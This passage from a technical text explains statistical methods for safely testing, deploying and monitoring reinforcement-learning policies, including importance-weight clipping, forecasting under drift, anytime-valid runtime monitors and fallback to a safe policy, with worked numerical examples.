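The weights become less useful as runs get longer. Suppose the incumbent chooses between two actions with equal probability at every step, while the candidate chooses the first one 60 per cent of the time. The average weight stays at 1, but the average squared weight grows by 4 per cent per step, reaching about 50 after 100 steps and 10¹⁷ after 1,000. Nearly all runs then have weights close to zero, and the estimate depends on a few extremely rare runs.

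Per-decision weighting often has lower variance than weighting whole runs, because it multiplies each cost by only the weights accumulated so far. But Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*, found that this is not always true.

Clipping controls the variance, but it could also let an unsafe candidate pass the test, which is more dangerous. In the same example, a ceiling of 2.72 keeps about half the weight at step 100 and only 0.2 per cent at step 1,000. The test would miss nearly all the costs that occur late in a run, and it would miss them because the candidate behaves so differently from the incumbent. The theorem rules this out by assuming that clipping never happens, but the published procedure does not check that assumption before deploying a candidate. Engineers can check it by averaging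 the clipped weights, and an average well below 1 is a reason to distrust a pass.

Dejavu's KL penalty keeps candidates close to the incumbent, so policies improve in small steps and each step needs its own test. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) instead allows a very different candidate to be adopted partially, by limiting how many times more likely an action may become than it was under the safe policy. Raising the limit moves the resulting policy from nearly the safe one to nearly the candidate. The method starts with a low limit and uses the safe policy's data to raise it for as long as the estimated risk, plus a margin for sampling error, stays acceptable.

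This lets engineers use part of an improvement that a test would have rejected as a whole. The method assumes that the environment does not change. Prinster and colleagues applied it to choosing which data points to label next and to designing biological molecules, where each choice or design counts as one decision. Their results therefore don't show how well it works for a robot that makes a thousand decisions per run.

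### When conditions drift

Passing a test on the incumbent policy's past runs is evidence only about the system as it was during those runs. If the environment can change arbitrarily, past data give no information about future performance, so any method must assume something about the change. In *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020) make this point and assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend. Their method uses importance sampling to estimate how the candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, then fits a curve to the estimates and extends it into the future. It replaces the incumbent only if the lower confidence bound on the candidate's future return is above the upper bound for the incumbent.

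The same idea applies to costs. Suppose a candidate policy's estimated cost has risen by 0.1 a month, from 1.0 to 1.9 over ten months, and the limit is 2. A test that pools all the data would use the average, 1.45, and may pass the policy. But if the trend continues, the cost will reach the limit next month and exceed it the month after.

This kind of forecasting suits gradual changes, such as a battery losing capacity. It fails when the change is sudden, such as damage to a robot, or when the policy itself causes the change, such as other drivers adapting to an automated car.

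Monitoring after deployment can detect changes that nobody forecast. It is also statistically easier than testing a candidate in advance, because the deployed policy generates its own data and no weights are needed. The betting game is reversed, so the gambler bets that the mean cost is above the limit. With costs of up to 10 per run, a limit of 2 and a stake of 2.5, a policy that costs 3 in every run would raise the capital above 20 after 14 runs and trigger an alarm. Those 14 runs would already have exceeded the limit, so monitoring shortens a violation but does not prevent it.

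*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposes tests that respond only when a change makes a model's performance significantly worse, because a monitor for every kind of change would raise many needless alarms. The tests can run continuously without increasing the false-alarm rate.

Some monitors can respond within a single run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a function B of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 in every unsafe state. If the expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most B's starting value. The monitor tracks evidence against this condition, multiplying it at each step by 1 + λ(change in B). If B rose by 0.02 at every step and λ were 5, the evidence would grow from 1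 by 10% per step and pass 20 after 32 steps.

At that threshold, the probability of a false alarm in any run is at most 5 per cent. The method does not limit the probability of a missed alarm, so the absence of an alarm does not show that the system is safe. An alarm indicates that the safety argument no longer fits the observed behaviour, not that an accident will follow. Cao and colleagues tested the method on a robot policy that follows instructions using camera images. They had the alarm trigger a preset intervention, which reduced the number of unsafe runs. Evaluating B and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.

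An alarm is useful only if the system has a safe policy to switch to. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a method that checks at every step whether to return control to a known safe policy. It adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the remaining cost if the new policy takes its next action and the safe one then takes over. The safe policy takes control if the total reaches the limit. With a limit of 10 and a cost so far of 6, the new policy may act if the estimate is 3 but not if it is 4 or more. The safety guarantee requires a learned model with reliable error estimates. If conditions have changed since the model's data were collected, both those estimates and the safety of the fallback policy need checking again.
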